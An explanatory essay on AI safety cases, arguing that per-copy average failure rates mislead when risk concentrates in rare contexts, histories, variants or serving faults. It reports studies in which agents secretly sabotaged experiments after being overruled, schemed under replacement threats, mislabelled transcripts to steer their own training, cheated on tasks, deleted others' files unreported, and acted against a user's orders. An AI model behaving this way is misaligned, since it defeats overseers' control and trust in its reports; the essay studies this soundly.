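# Safety Cases That Assume Every Deployed Copy of an AI Behaves Like the Average One

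## What a safety case claims, and what a deployed copy is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and driverless cars, and researchers and companies have recently begun to adapt the method to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the evidence about an AI model comes from tests in which researchers run the model many times and calculate how often, on average, it does something harmful. The developer then releases millions of copies of the model, each doing a different task for a different person, some in conditions that no tester tried and some in contact with one another. The safety case therefore depends on inferring how the whole deployment will behave from the average test run, and that inference can be wrong even when every test result is correct.

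### The parts of a safety case

The safety case entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Before that, companies in dangerous industries mostly showed that their products were safe by showing that they had followed set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because a company could follow every rule without assessing the safety of the whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes its replacement as an argument about outcomes, which assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. An internal or outside reviewer checks the safety case, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead.

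Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts, and they sketch each part for an imaginary AI model:

- **Objectives**, or the top claim. In the sketch, the developer claims that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
- **Arguments**, a hierarchy of smaller claims that together imply the top claim.
- **Evidence** for those claims, such as test results and reports from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults.
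- **Scope**, the setting in which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

The sketch is only an illustration. Some critics argue that safety cases create false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Still, the format has a clear advantage in that a developer has to explain why its test results imply that the risk is low enough, rather than just list the tests it ran.

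In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) take the top claim to be that a whole collection of AI systems will probably not cause a catastrophe during a stated period, the deployment window. They suggest 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Their example of such a collection is OpenAI's "millions of GPT-4 instances", together with the contractors who review flagged outputs. The 0.1% limit therefore applies to all of those instances combined over the whole window, while a test result describes single runs.

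Developers can support the top claim in several ways, and two of them lean heavily on observed behaviour.

Clymer and colleagues use the term "inability argument" for the argument that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nothing restrained it. To support it, a red team works out how the model might cause one, designs tasks that stand in for the necessary steps, and shows that the model fails them even after extra training aimed at the task.

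In a trustworthiness argument, evaluators claim that a model would not cause harm even though it is able to. They observe the model in a wide variety of circumstances, find that it behaves as its developer intended, and argue that it will continue to do so after release.

Clymer and colleagues add control arguments, which rest on monitoring and other restraints around the model, and deference arguments, which rest on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Averages are the biggest problem for trustworthiness arguments, because their evidence is often a rate of bad behaviour. Inability arguments have this problem too. A model that completes a dangerous task once in 10,000 attempts will usually look incapable in a test of 100 attempts, but a large deployment may include enough attempts for it to succeed.

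### Copies, contexts and fleets

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. To serve many people at once, a company loads the same weights onto many machines and runs many separate sessions. Each running session is a *copy*, or instance. The *fleet* is all the copies that run in a deployment over a stated period.

Copies of one model share their weights but differ in two ways, the first of which is chance. A model produces text in small pieces. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Two copies can therefore give different answers to the same input, and an early difference can grow as each copy builds on what it has already written.

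The other is *context*, which is everything a copy is given or accumulates, including the system prompt (standing instructions from the business that runs the service), the task, documents, tools, memory and the earlier turns of the conversation. Context used to be little more than a conversation, but it can now hold much more. One example is OpenAI's "dots", personal agents launched in September 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that a dot learns its user's preferences, remembers past conversations and decisions, works through whatever apps the user has connected, and follows rules the user has written. Two dots may start out nearly identical, but after a month one may hold a landlord's correspondence and access to a bank account, and the other a student's lecture notes. In December 2026, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing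 dots to more people in ChatGPT*), so long-lived, personal contexts are no longer limited to a few expensive accounts.

Safety cases were developed for systems such as reactors and aircraft, and they fit AI awkwardly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas a generative model's behaviour varies with its prompts and its risks vary with the setting. An AI evaluator can inspect the weights that will run, as a nuclear engineer can inspect a reactor, but most of the contexts the weights will run in do not exist yet.

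### The scale of use and the scale of testing

Safety evaluations are small compared with deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations usually use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users sent it more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, ChatGPT took about a thirtieth of a second to receive as many messages as there are prompts in a 1,000-prompt evaluation. By September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so it probably now receives well over 2.5 billion messages a day.

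At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour that appears once in a million messages appears 2,500 times a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the work by Jones and colleagues, gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. A jailbreak might never work in thousands of attempts during an evaluation and still succeed at least once in a million attempts after release.

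One copy can handle many messages. If a typical session ran to ten messages, 2.5 billion messages a day would mean 250 million copies. A single copy working as an agent may take hundreds of actions in response to one request, so a message count can greatly understate the number of actions. Failure rates per message, per session and per action can differ by orders of magnitude for the same model, so a safety case needs to specify which one it uses.

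Agents are a smaller but fast-moving part of total use. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its ChatGPT Work product together had more than 35 million weekly users in September 2026, according to 三易生活's Chinese-language report *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). The number of agents working side by side varies widely. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analyzed usage data from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and found that most users run only one or two agents most of the time. Willison (2026), however, describes FastRender, a web browser that thousands of coding agents built in parallel. Contact between copies matters little for an ordinary Claude Code user, but in a project like FastRender, copies work on each other's output, which a test of one copy alone does not cover.

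### How risk differs from one input to the next

Four terms let us state the problem exactly, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose people use an AI assistant to tidy the files on their computers, and the behaviour of concern is deleting a file the user wanted to keep.

Take a single request, with its exact wording, folder and tools, and give it to 1,000 fresh copies. If two of them delete a wanted file, the *elicitation probability* of that input is about 0.002. In general it is the probability that one sampled output to a given input shows a stated behaviour. Jones and colleagues write it, in slightly simplified notation, as

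p(x) = P[B(o) = 1],

where x is the input, o is an output that the model produces at random in response to x, and B(o) is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. One run gives only a yes or a no. Repeated runs on the same input can show a risk that one run would usually miss: Jones and colleagues found many queries with elicitation probabilities that were below 0.01 but above zero, including jailbreaks that the model refused on most attempts.

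The *deployment distribution* is the mix of contexts that copies meet in real use and how often each occurs. For the file assistant, it might be mostly requests to sort photographs, with some to clear out a downloads folder and a few to merge two office drives. Outsiders can see only part of this mix. OpenAI publishes statistics on what people use ChatGPT for, but its *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, where much of the agentic work takes place. The mix also changes, so a test set that matched real use a year ago may no longer match it. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users in a sample of recent accounts sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. More than half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English.

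The *tail* is the small share of inputs or outputs with the highest risk. Most tidying requests may be almost harmless, while one in 10,000 combines a vague instruction with an unusual folder and has a far higher elicitation probability. To mark off the tail, Jones and colleagues define a threshold, Q(n), such that one query in n has an elicitation probability at or above it. Among 10,000 requests, about one should reach Q(10,000).

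A *rare mode* is a small, distinct group of contexts in which the failure probability is far above the usual one. Suppose one user in 100,000 keeps a folder that mirrors another, so that deleting an apparent duplicate also destroys the original, and the assistant makes this mistake half the time. Suppose also that on all other requests it deletes a wanted file once in a million. Every million requests would then lead to about five losses from the mirrored folders and one from everything else. Five-sixths of the damage would come from a group of users that a representative test of 1,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of including.

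### The averaging step

Now suppose that a developer has seen k failures in m test runs and wants to draw a conclusion about a fleet of N copies. The move from the measured rate to the fleet is the *averaging step*. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. The test set resembles deployment: each kind of context turns up in the tests as often as it does in the deployment distribution.
2. The measured rate, k/m, is the true rate, p.
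3. Each copy has that rate: whatever its context, it fails with probability p.
4. Copies fail independently: a failure in one does not change the chance of a failure in another.
5. Harm grows in proportion to the number of failures: a thousand failures do a thousand times the harm of one.

The conclusion is that the fleet will produce about N × p failures, with little random variation, and that the total harm will be N × p times the harm of a single failure.

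A developer who sees one failure in 1,000 test runs would expect 1,000 failures from a fleet of a million copies. The standard deviation is about 32, so the total would almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. If somebody loses an hour's work to each failure, the total loss is about 1,000 hours. The developer could weigh that against the benefits and reasonably decide to go ahead.

For a catastrophe, the quantity of interest is the chance of even one failure. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and compute it as

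1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N),

where each pᵢ is the elicitation probability of one deployed query. Multiplying the terms in this way relies on independence. If every copy also has the same rate, the formula shrinks to 1 − (1 − p)^N. A one-in-a-million failure rate then gives a fleet of a million copies a 63% chance of at least one failure. To keep that chance down to the 0.1% in Clymer and colleagues' example, the rate per copy would have to be about one in a billion.

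Writers on safety cases discuss the first two premises, though under other names. Clymer and colleagues warn of distribution shift, for example when evaluators put less effort into finding jailbreaks than users collectively will. They also warn of "black swans", inputs that are too rare to appear in testing but still appear in deployment. Jones and colleagues state that they assume test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

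The other three premises usually go unstated. The wording often implies one of them, that every copy has the same rate. In the standard trustworthiness argument that Clymer and colleagues set out, evaluators show that "the AI systems" behave well, and the argument then holds that "the AI systems" will continue to behave well during deployment. The same phrase covers both tested runs and untested copies. The phrase "the model would not do it" has the same effect.

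Independence gets somewhat more attention, since Clymer and colleagues ask developers to assess harm from interactions between parts of the deployed system. But copies can also fail together without interacting, for instance because they have all read the same misleading web page. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch already departs from proportional harm, since a single coordinated failure might count as an event with 1,000 deaths, but a thousand unconnected accidents with one death each would not.

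## What makes copies of the same model behave differently

The averaging step assumes that every copy fails at the measured rate, whatever its context. But copies differ for several reasons, ranging from rounding errors to a month of accumulated memory. An ordinary evaluation captures some of these differences but misses others because the evaluator holds the factors that cause them constant from the first run.

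### Chance

The probabilities that the software uses to pick each piece of text come from scores that the model gives to the possible pieces. A setting called temperature, T, controls the conversion:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of piece i. Suppose the file-tidying assistant is choosing between the words "move" and "delete", and "move" scores two points higher. At a temperature of 1 it picks "delete" 12% of the time, and at 0.5 about 2% of the time. At zero the software simply takes the piece with the highest score.

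Even at temperature zero, two copies given the same input can produce different outputs. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and everything the copy writes afterwards may change.

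In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's results vary across identical attempts. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Each model tried each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider let users set it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ran at their default settings, so random sampling probably added to their variation.

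For each task, the researchers took the share of successful runs, p̂, and computed a consistency score of (2p̂ − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs or in none scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Averaged over tasks, consistency was low for all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. With only five runs, the score tends to overstate consistency. A task that an agent solves exactly half the time would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

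An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. One agent might solve the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, while another has a 60% chance of solving each one. Both average 60%, but a developer can list and work around only the first agent's failures.

Researchers use two measures to show the difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each try succeeds independently with probability 0.9, pass@8 is almost 1, while pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A refund agent with a 90% success rate would then have less than a 50% chance of handling all eight of eight identical requests correctly.

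Misbehaviour also varies between runs. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models into fictional jobs and ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, a research agent at an AI company learns that its managers have overruled its objection to an experiment on another AI model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, openly interfered without permission in eight, and left it alone in one. Some of this variation came from a second AI, which played the agent's colleagues and did not say exactly the same things each time. Still, an evaluator who ran the scenario once would have seen only one of these three results and could not have known how typical it was.

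Ordinary evaluations do sample random variation in a model's behavior, since its random choices differ from run to run. But Rabanser and colleagues point out that agent benchmarks typically report a single run of each task. One run per task is enough to estimate an average over tasks, but far too little to estimate the elicitation probability of any one task.

### Instructions, tools and wording

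Changing one sentence in the system prompt can shift the probabilities of everything the model outputs afterward. Businesses also connect their own tools to the model, and users word the same request in many ways.

Some models are sensitive even to changes that don't affect a task's meaning. Rabanser and colleagues had an AI rewrite each task five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In separate tests, they made tool calls fail at random and changed the format of the data agents received. Most models handled the failures and new formats well, but some performed much worse when tasks were reworded, especially on the GAIA benchmark. The researchers suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to the same few valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can start an agent on a different search, with the error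 growing at each step. If so, rewording matters more when agents have more freedom in how they carry out a task.

Substantive changes can have much larger effects. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in *SchemeArena* to study scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the assigned task. Each gives an agent a harmless task and tools, and the researchers can add features such as a long-term goal or a threat of replacement. In one scenario, an AI auditor at a bank has the long-term goal of making the bank dependent on it so that it stays deployed.

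With no features added, the older models tested schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Adding only a long-term goal raised the rate to 74% to 81% for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding only pressure, such as the threat of replacement, raised it by two to eight percentage points.

These rates are too high to apply to real use. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in a trial run, and the trial runs included a long-term goal and a hint. This selection inflates the rates and probably also the effect of the goal. The goals also come close to instructions to misbehave, and human reviewers disagreed with about one in six of the AI judge's findings of scheming. The experiment is good evidence that a goal in the prompt matters much more than pressure, but weaker evidence of how large its effect is.

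Lynch and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing one sentence in a prompt. They collected 18 transcripts in which an AI refused an instruction and asked other models to label whether it had complied, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". One version of the prompt warned that transcripts labeled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models not to behave that way. Another version gave the same warning about the "compliant" label. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls with the first version and 3.3% with the second.

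The refusals concerned mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems, topics the researchers chose because Claude models tend to care about them. GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11.1% of the transcripts with the first version, but the researchers had not searched for topics that might sway it as strongly, so the results are not a fair basis for ranking the two companies' models. The experiment does show that one sentence about consequences can change a model's error rate by a factor of more than 20 while the task and the right answer stay the same.

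Prompts can also reduce misbehaviour, though unevenly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, running each combination once. With the ordinary prompt, models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure cut this to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to. Each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so chance may explain some of those increases. Even so, a developer cannot safely assume that a prompt that reduces cheating in most models will reduce it in its own.

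Averages over scenarios raise a similar problem. The security startup Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's rate as a mean over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

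Gemini 4 Neon's mean cheating rate across the 25 scenarios was 8.0%. The mean would be the same if the model cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. GPT-6.2 Astra's mean of 0.8% could come entirely from a single scenario in which it cheated in 20% of runs. If so, a company whose work resembled that scenario should plan for a rate of 20%.

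An ordinary evaluation covers many tasks, but it usually runs each one with a single system prompt and set of tools, chosen by the evaluator. It therefore samples the variation between tasks fairly well but hardly samples the variation between customers' instructions.

### Long sessions and memory

A copy builds on its own earlier output, so a chance choice in the first minute can influence what it does an hour later. Memory software saves notes from one session and loads them into the next, which extends the effect across sessions.

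*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) isolated the effect of earlier experience on cheating. Agents running on frontier models worked on problems with an automated check and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Some saw a cheat that had been accepted, while others saw an empty record. Vaid then gave both groups a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen the accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

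Both groups started the new problem in the same situation and differed only in their histories. An evaluator who gave every agent a fresh start would probably have found a rate close to the lower one, because 33% of agents cheated in the first round of Vaid's experiments, before they had seen any teammate's work. That figure would have been correct for new copies but less than half the true rate for copies whose experience had led them to cheat more.

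Behaviour can also change within a single session as a copy learns more. In another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the agent sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it sent the same figure, then found stronger evidence of fraud and, against the founder's orders, warned the investors. The two runs would have looked identical in a test that ended after the first request.

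Histories that take weeks to build up are hard to test, so Lynch and colleagues invented them. In their sabotage scenario, the research agent could read old messages about two months of work it had supposedly done. Inventing histories is much faster, but researchers can write only a few, and Lynch and colleagues were looking for dramatic failures. A fleet of personal agents like OpenAI's dots creates millions of histories that nobody designed, most of them dull.

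Most evaluations start each run with a clean context and stop when the task ends, so they do not test copies that have accumulated history. Even SchemeArena leaves memory that lasts across sessions to future work.

### Variants sold under one name

One product name can cover several sets of weights. A business may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on its own examples, and this can weaken safety behaviour that the original developer tested. A company that hosts the model may compress it to save money, often through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A four-bit version needs about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, but it rounds the weights far more coarsely because four bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits.

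Compression can change a model's behaviour without changing its score. Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 questions, a compressed version gets 50 wrong that the original got right, and 50 right that the original got wrong. The two versions have the same score but differ on a tenth of the questions. If the test measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests, people who see only the score would not know that the compressed version complies with some requests the original refused.

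Copies with identical weights can behave differently if their settings differ. Lynch and colleagues first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the labelling task with a limit of 10,000 tokens, the small pieces in which a model reads and writes text. It gave the wrong label in 50.0% of calls, and the rate rose to 74.4% with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Under the lower limit, the model had often run out of tokens while deliberating, before it gave any label. If a developer had tested the model with the lower limit and sold it with the higher one, the measured rate would have been too low for every customer.

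A fine-tuned or compressed variant has different weights from the original, so it is not strictly a copy. Evaluators normally test the version and settings the developer gives them. A safety case that refers to the model only by its product name can therefore seem to cover variants that nobody tested.

### Faults in serving

The machines and software that run a model can also make copies differ. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report degraded or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that this first looked like normal variation. Anthropic eventually traced the reports to three separate bugs in a service that ran across three hardware platforms:

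- An error in routing, the process that assigns requests to servers, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.
- A misconfiguration corrupted some of the models' output.
- A compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, mishandled the step that picks out the highest-scoring candidates for the next piece of text. This bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Opus 3.

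How long the problem lasted depended on the model and on where the customer bought it. According to a timeline by FAUN.dev, Anthropic reversed the misconfiguration on September 2 and fixed the routing on September 4, but did not complete the routing fix on Google's cloud service until September 16 and on Amazon's until September 18. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on September 17.

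The complaints were about the quality of answers, and there is no sign in these accounts that Claude became more dangerous. But the same software selects the words of both ordinary answers and refusals, so a serving fault could in principle affect safety. Suppose that 16% of requests reached faulty servers and that the fault made harmful behaviour ten times as likely. The average rate over all requests would be 2.44 times the normal rate, but customers on the faulty servers would face ten times the normal rate, and the rate for everyone else would not change.

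A pre-release evaluation on one hardware platform cannot detect faults that appear months later or on other platforms. In this case, users helped expose the problem because bad answers were common enough to annoy them. They would be much less likely to notice if a rare kind of harmful behaviour became ten times more common.

### Variation that is redrawn and variation that persists

How long each draw lasts is the most important property of a source of variation in the mathematics of a fleet. The software makes a new random choice at every output, while a system prompt stays in place for the whole session, and often for every session that one business runs.

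| Source | How long one draw lasts | What an evaluator must vary to sample it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of text, rounding | One output | Nothing: repeat the same input |
| Wording of a request | Usually the rest of the session | Paraphrases of each task |
| System prompt and tools | The session, often all of a business's sessions | Prompts and toolsets from many businesses |
| Accumulated history | The rest of the session, or longer with memory | Long histories of many kinds |
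| Variant or setting | As long as the customer uses it | Every version on sale |
| Serving fault | One request, or longer if a session stays on one server | Hardware platforms and dates |

The categories can overlap. Once a copy has written a randomly chosen sentence, that sentence becomes part of its history and may affect its behavior for the rest of the session.

Suppose that a fleet runs a million sessions of 100 actions each, and that on average 1% of actions fail. If each action independently has a 1% risk of failing, about 63% of sessions will contain at least one failure, and few will contain more than four. If the variation is instead entirely persistent, 1% of sessions might have a context in which every action fails, while the rest have no failures, so 10,000 sessions will contain 100 failures each. The fleet has the same average failure rate and produces a million failures in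 both cases.

An evaluator who tests one action in each of 1,000 sessions will find about ten failures in either fleet, and so cannot tell them apart. If the evaluator instead runs the same number of tests by checking all 100 actions in each of ten sessions, they will again find about ten failures in the first fleet. In the second, there is a 90% chance they will find none, because all ten sessions will probably be good ones.

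When variation persists throughout a session, the useful sample size is the number of sessions, however many actions each one contains. If the variation comes from a system prompt that a business uses in all its sessions, the useful sample size shrinks to the number of businesses.

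## When an average failure rate is enough and when it misleads

A developer who knows a fleet's true average failure rate can calculate how many failures to expect without knowing how the rate varies from copy to copy. But fleets with the same average can do very different amounts of harm.

### The expected number of failures

Suppose that N copies each take k actions, and that copy i fails with probability pᵢ on each action. Copy i then produces k × pᵢ failures on average, and the whole fleet produces

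expected failures = k(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) = N × k × p̄,

where p̄ is the mean of the pᵢ. This uses only the rule that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. It holds however unequal the rates are, and it holds even if copies fail together. The averaging step includes the premise that every copy has the same rate, but the expected count does not need it.

If some copies take more actions than others, the average failure rate has to weight each copy by the number of actions it takes. Suppose half the copies take 10 actions each and fail once per million actions, while the other half take 1,000 actions each and fail once per 10,000. The unweighted mean of the two rates is about one failure per 20,000 actions. But the second group takes nearly all the actions, so the fleet fails about once per 10,000.

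*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to language models. Broadwater samples the same prompts many times, estimates the probability of an unsafe response, and extrapolates to the number of failures expected under sustained use. He treats responses as independent trials but calls this a practical approximation, and warns that the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if responses are correlated. Correlation would widen the range of likely failure totals without changing the expected total.

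### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose ten million copies take 100 actions each, for a billion actions in all. In case A, every copy fails with probability one in a million per action. In case B, one copy in 100,000 is in a context where it fails with probability 0.1 per action, and the rest never fail.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate per action | One in a million | One in a million |
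| Expected failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Copies that fail at least once | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Failures per failing copy | Almost always one | About ten |
| Copies that fail at least five times | Practically none | About 98 |

In case A, the chance that a given copy fails at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100, or about one in 10,000, so we should expect about 1,000 such copies out of ten million. A copy's 100 actions form 4,950 pairs, and the chance that both actions in a pair fail is one in a trillion, so the expected number of copies that fail twice is about 0.05. The expected number that fail five times is below one in a quadrillion.

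In case B, 100 copies are in the bad context, and each fails an average of ten times in its 100 actions. Each has about a 2.4% chance of failing four times or fewer, so about 98 of the 100 fail at least five times.

If each failure wastes an hour of somebody's time, both fleets waste 1,000 hours and the average is all the developer needs to know. The average misleads if serious harm takes five bad actions by one copy, such as finding a password, using it, copying private files, sending them out and deleting the log. Case A would then produce practically no such incidents and case B about 98.

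Concentration also has an advantage, because a copy that fails repeatedly is easier to catch. If a monitor stopped each copy after its first failure, total failures in case B would fall from 1,000 to about 100, while case A would hardly change. A monitor that caught half of failures would still cut the case B total to about 200, and only about six copies would fail five or more times.

### Why unequal rates mean fewer failing copies

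A copy with failure probability p fails at least once in k independent actions with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use the same formula for a model that makes k attempts at one problem, and then average it over problems of different difficulty. For a fleet, the average over copies satisfies

1 − E[(1 − p)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^k,

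where E means the average over copies. The left side is the true share of copies that fail at least once, and the right side is the share that somebody would calculate from the mean rate alone. With two or more actions per copy, the two sides are equal only if every copy has the same rate.

Suppose each copy takes two actions, and half the copies fail with probability 0.2 on each action while the other half never fail. The mean failure rate is 0.1. If every copy had that rate, 19% of copies would fail at least once and 1% would fail both times. With the unequal rates, 18% fail at least once and 2% fail both times. Each share changes by one percentage point, which is the variance of the failure rate across copies.

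A second failure by the same copy adds to the number of failures but not to the number of failing copies. When a few copies have most of the risk, more of the failures are repeats, so the same total comes from fewer copies. Mathematically, a copy with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^k chance of no failures in k independent trials. This function is convex in p (its curve bends upwards), so its average over unequal rates is higher than its value at the average rate.

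When failures are concentrated in a few copies, assuming that every copy has the average failure rate can overstate the chance of a catastrophe that takes only one failure. Suppose 10 million copies each take 100 actions, and the average rate is one failure per billion actions, so the expected number of failures is one. If every copy has that rate, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If instead each copy has a one-in-100-million chance of landing in a context where it fails 10% of the time, and never fails otherwise, the expected number is still one, but the chance of any failure is only 9.5%. However, a fleet with one such copy would probably have about ten failures.

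The chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures, however much failure rates vary between copies and whether or not copies fail together. A developer who knew that the expected number was 0.001 could therefore claim a risk of at most 0.1% without knowing how copies differ. For a billion actions, that would require a mean rate of one failure per trillion actions, which no ordinary test can establish.

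### How concentrated failures are in practice

Measured failure rates look more like case B than case A. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two small open models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They sampled five responses per prompt in one run and 150 in another. Gemma 3n E4B gave unsafe responses 0.63% of the time in both runs, so five samples per prompt were enough to estimate its average.

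If every prompt had carried that 0.63% risk, about 3,490 of them would have produced at least one unsafe response in 150 samples. Only 290 did, which at the measured rate works out to an average of about 19 failures each. The other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had a rate of 7.54% in the longer run. If every prompt had shared that rate, practically all of them would have failed at least once, but only 1,554 did.

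An automated judge labelled the responses, and it agreed with a human reviewer on only 80% of a sample of 200. Consistently mislabelling responses to particular prompts would make failures look more concentrated than they are, while random mistakes would hide some of the concentration. The prompts also come from a benchmark, so the figures are weak evidence of how concentrated failures are in ordinary use. Still, labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the twelvefold gap between 3,490 and 290.

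Failure rates can differ even between prompts that look almost alike. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) groups its tasks into 136 families of four similar prompts and runs each prompt six times per model. Each of the 12 best models failed on just one of the four prompts in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed at all. Chance would often produce that pattern when failures are rare, but different models also tended to fail on the same prompt, which is better evidence. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of failed runs on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt.

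But some differences between contexts hardly affect the failure rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures on problems built from templates were spread roughly evenly across the names, drinks and locations in the text but concentrated on a few specific values of some of the numbers. An evaluator who varied only the names could run thousands of tests and miss nearly all of this concentration.

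### The conditions under which an average is enough

If each failure does harm h, the expected total harm is h × N × k × p̄. A safety case can rest on that figure alone under five conditions:

1. The developer knows p̄ for the actions that copies will take in the real deployment.
2. Copies fail independently of one another.
3. Harm is proportional to the number of failures.
4. Nobody selects the contexts in which the model is most likely to fail.
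5. No group of users has a risk that matters on its own.

Even the expected count is unreliable if the mean is unknown. The bad context in case B, like the mirrored folders in the file-tidying example, would probably not appear in a test of 1,000 copies, and the measured failure rate would then be zero. How much a developer can learn about the mean from a clean test is a separate statistical question.

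If copies do not fail independently, the expected number of failures stays the same, but the actual total can be far from it. In case A, the standard deviation of the total is about 32. Suppose instead that copies normally never fail, but a faulty update has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving every copy a failure rate of one in 1,000. The expected total is still 1,000 failures, but the fleet will have either none or about a million. Repeated failures within a single copy increase the spread much less. If each copy in case B enters the bad context independently, the standard deviation rises only to about 104.

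In the five-action theft, the expected number of failures is correct but doesn't determine the harm, because the harm is not proportional to the number of failures. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the opposite situation, which he calls low-stakes. No small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. To define this formally, he multiplies the most harm one decision can do by the number of decisions made before the developer can retrain the model, and requires the product to be small compared with everything at stake.

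Low stakes are harder to ensure in a large fleet, because every copy's decisions count towards the total damage. If a fleet took a billion actions between one retraining and the next, and each could do at most one cent of damage, the total could reach $10 million. Low stakes also do not guarantee safety. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps that people do not understand. The average failure rate would then be the right quantity to use, but nobody could measure it.

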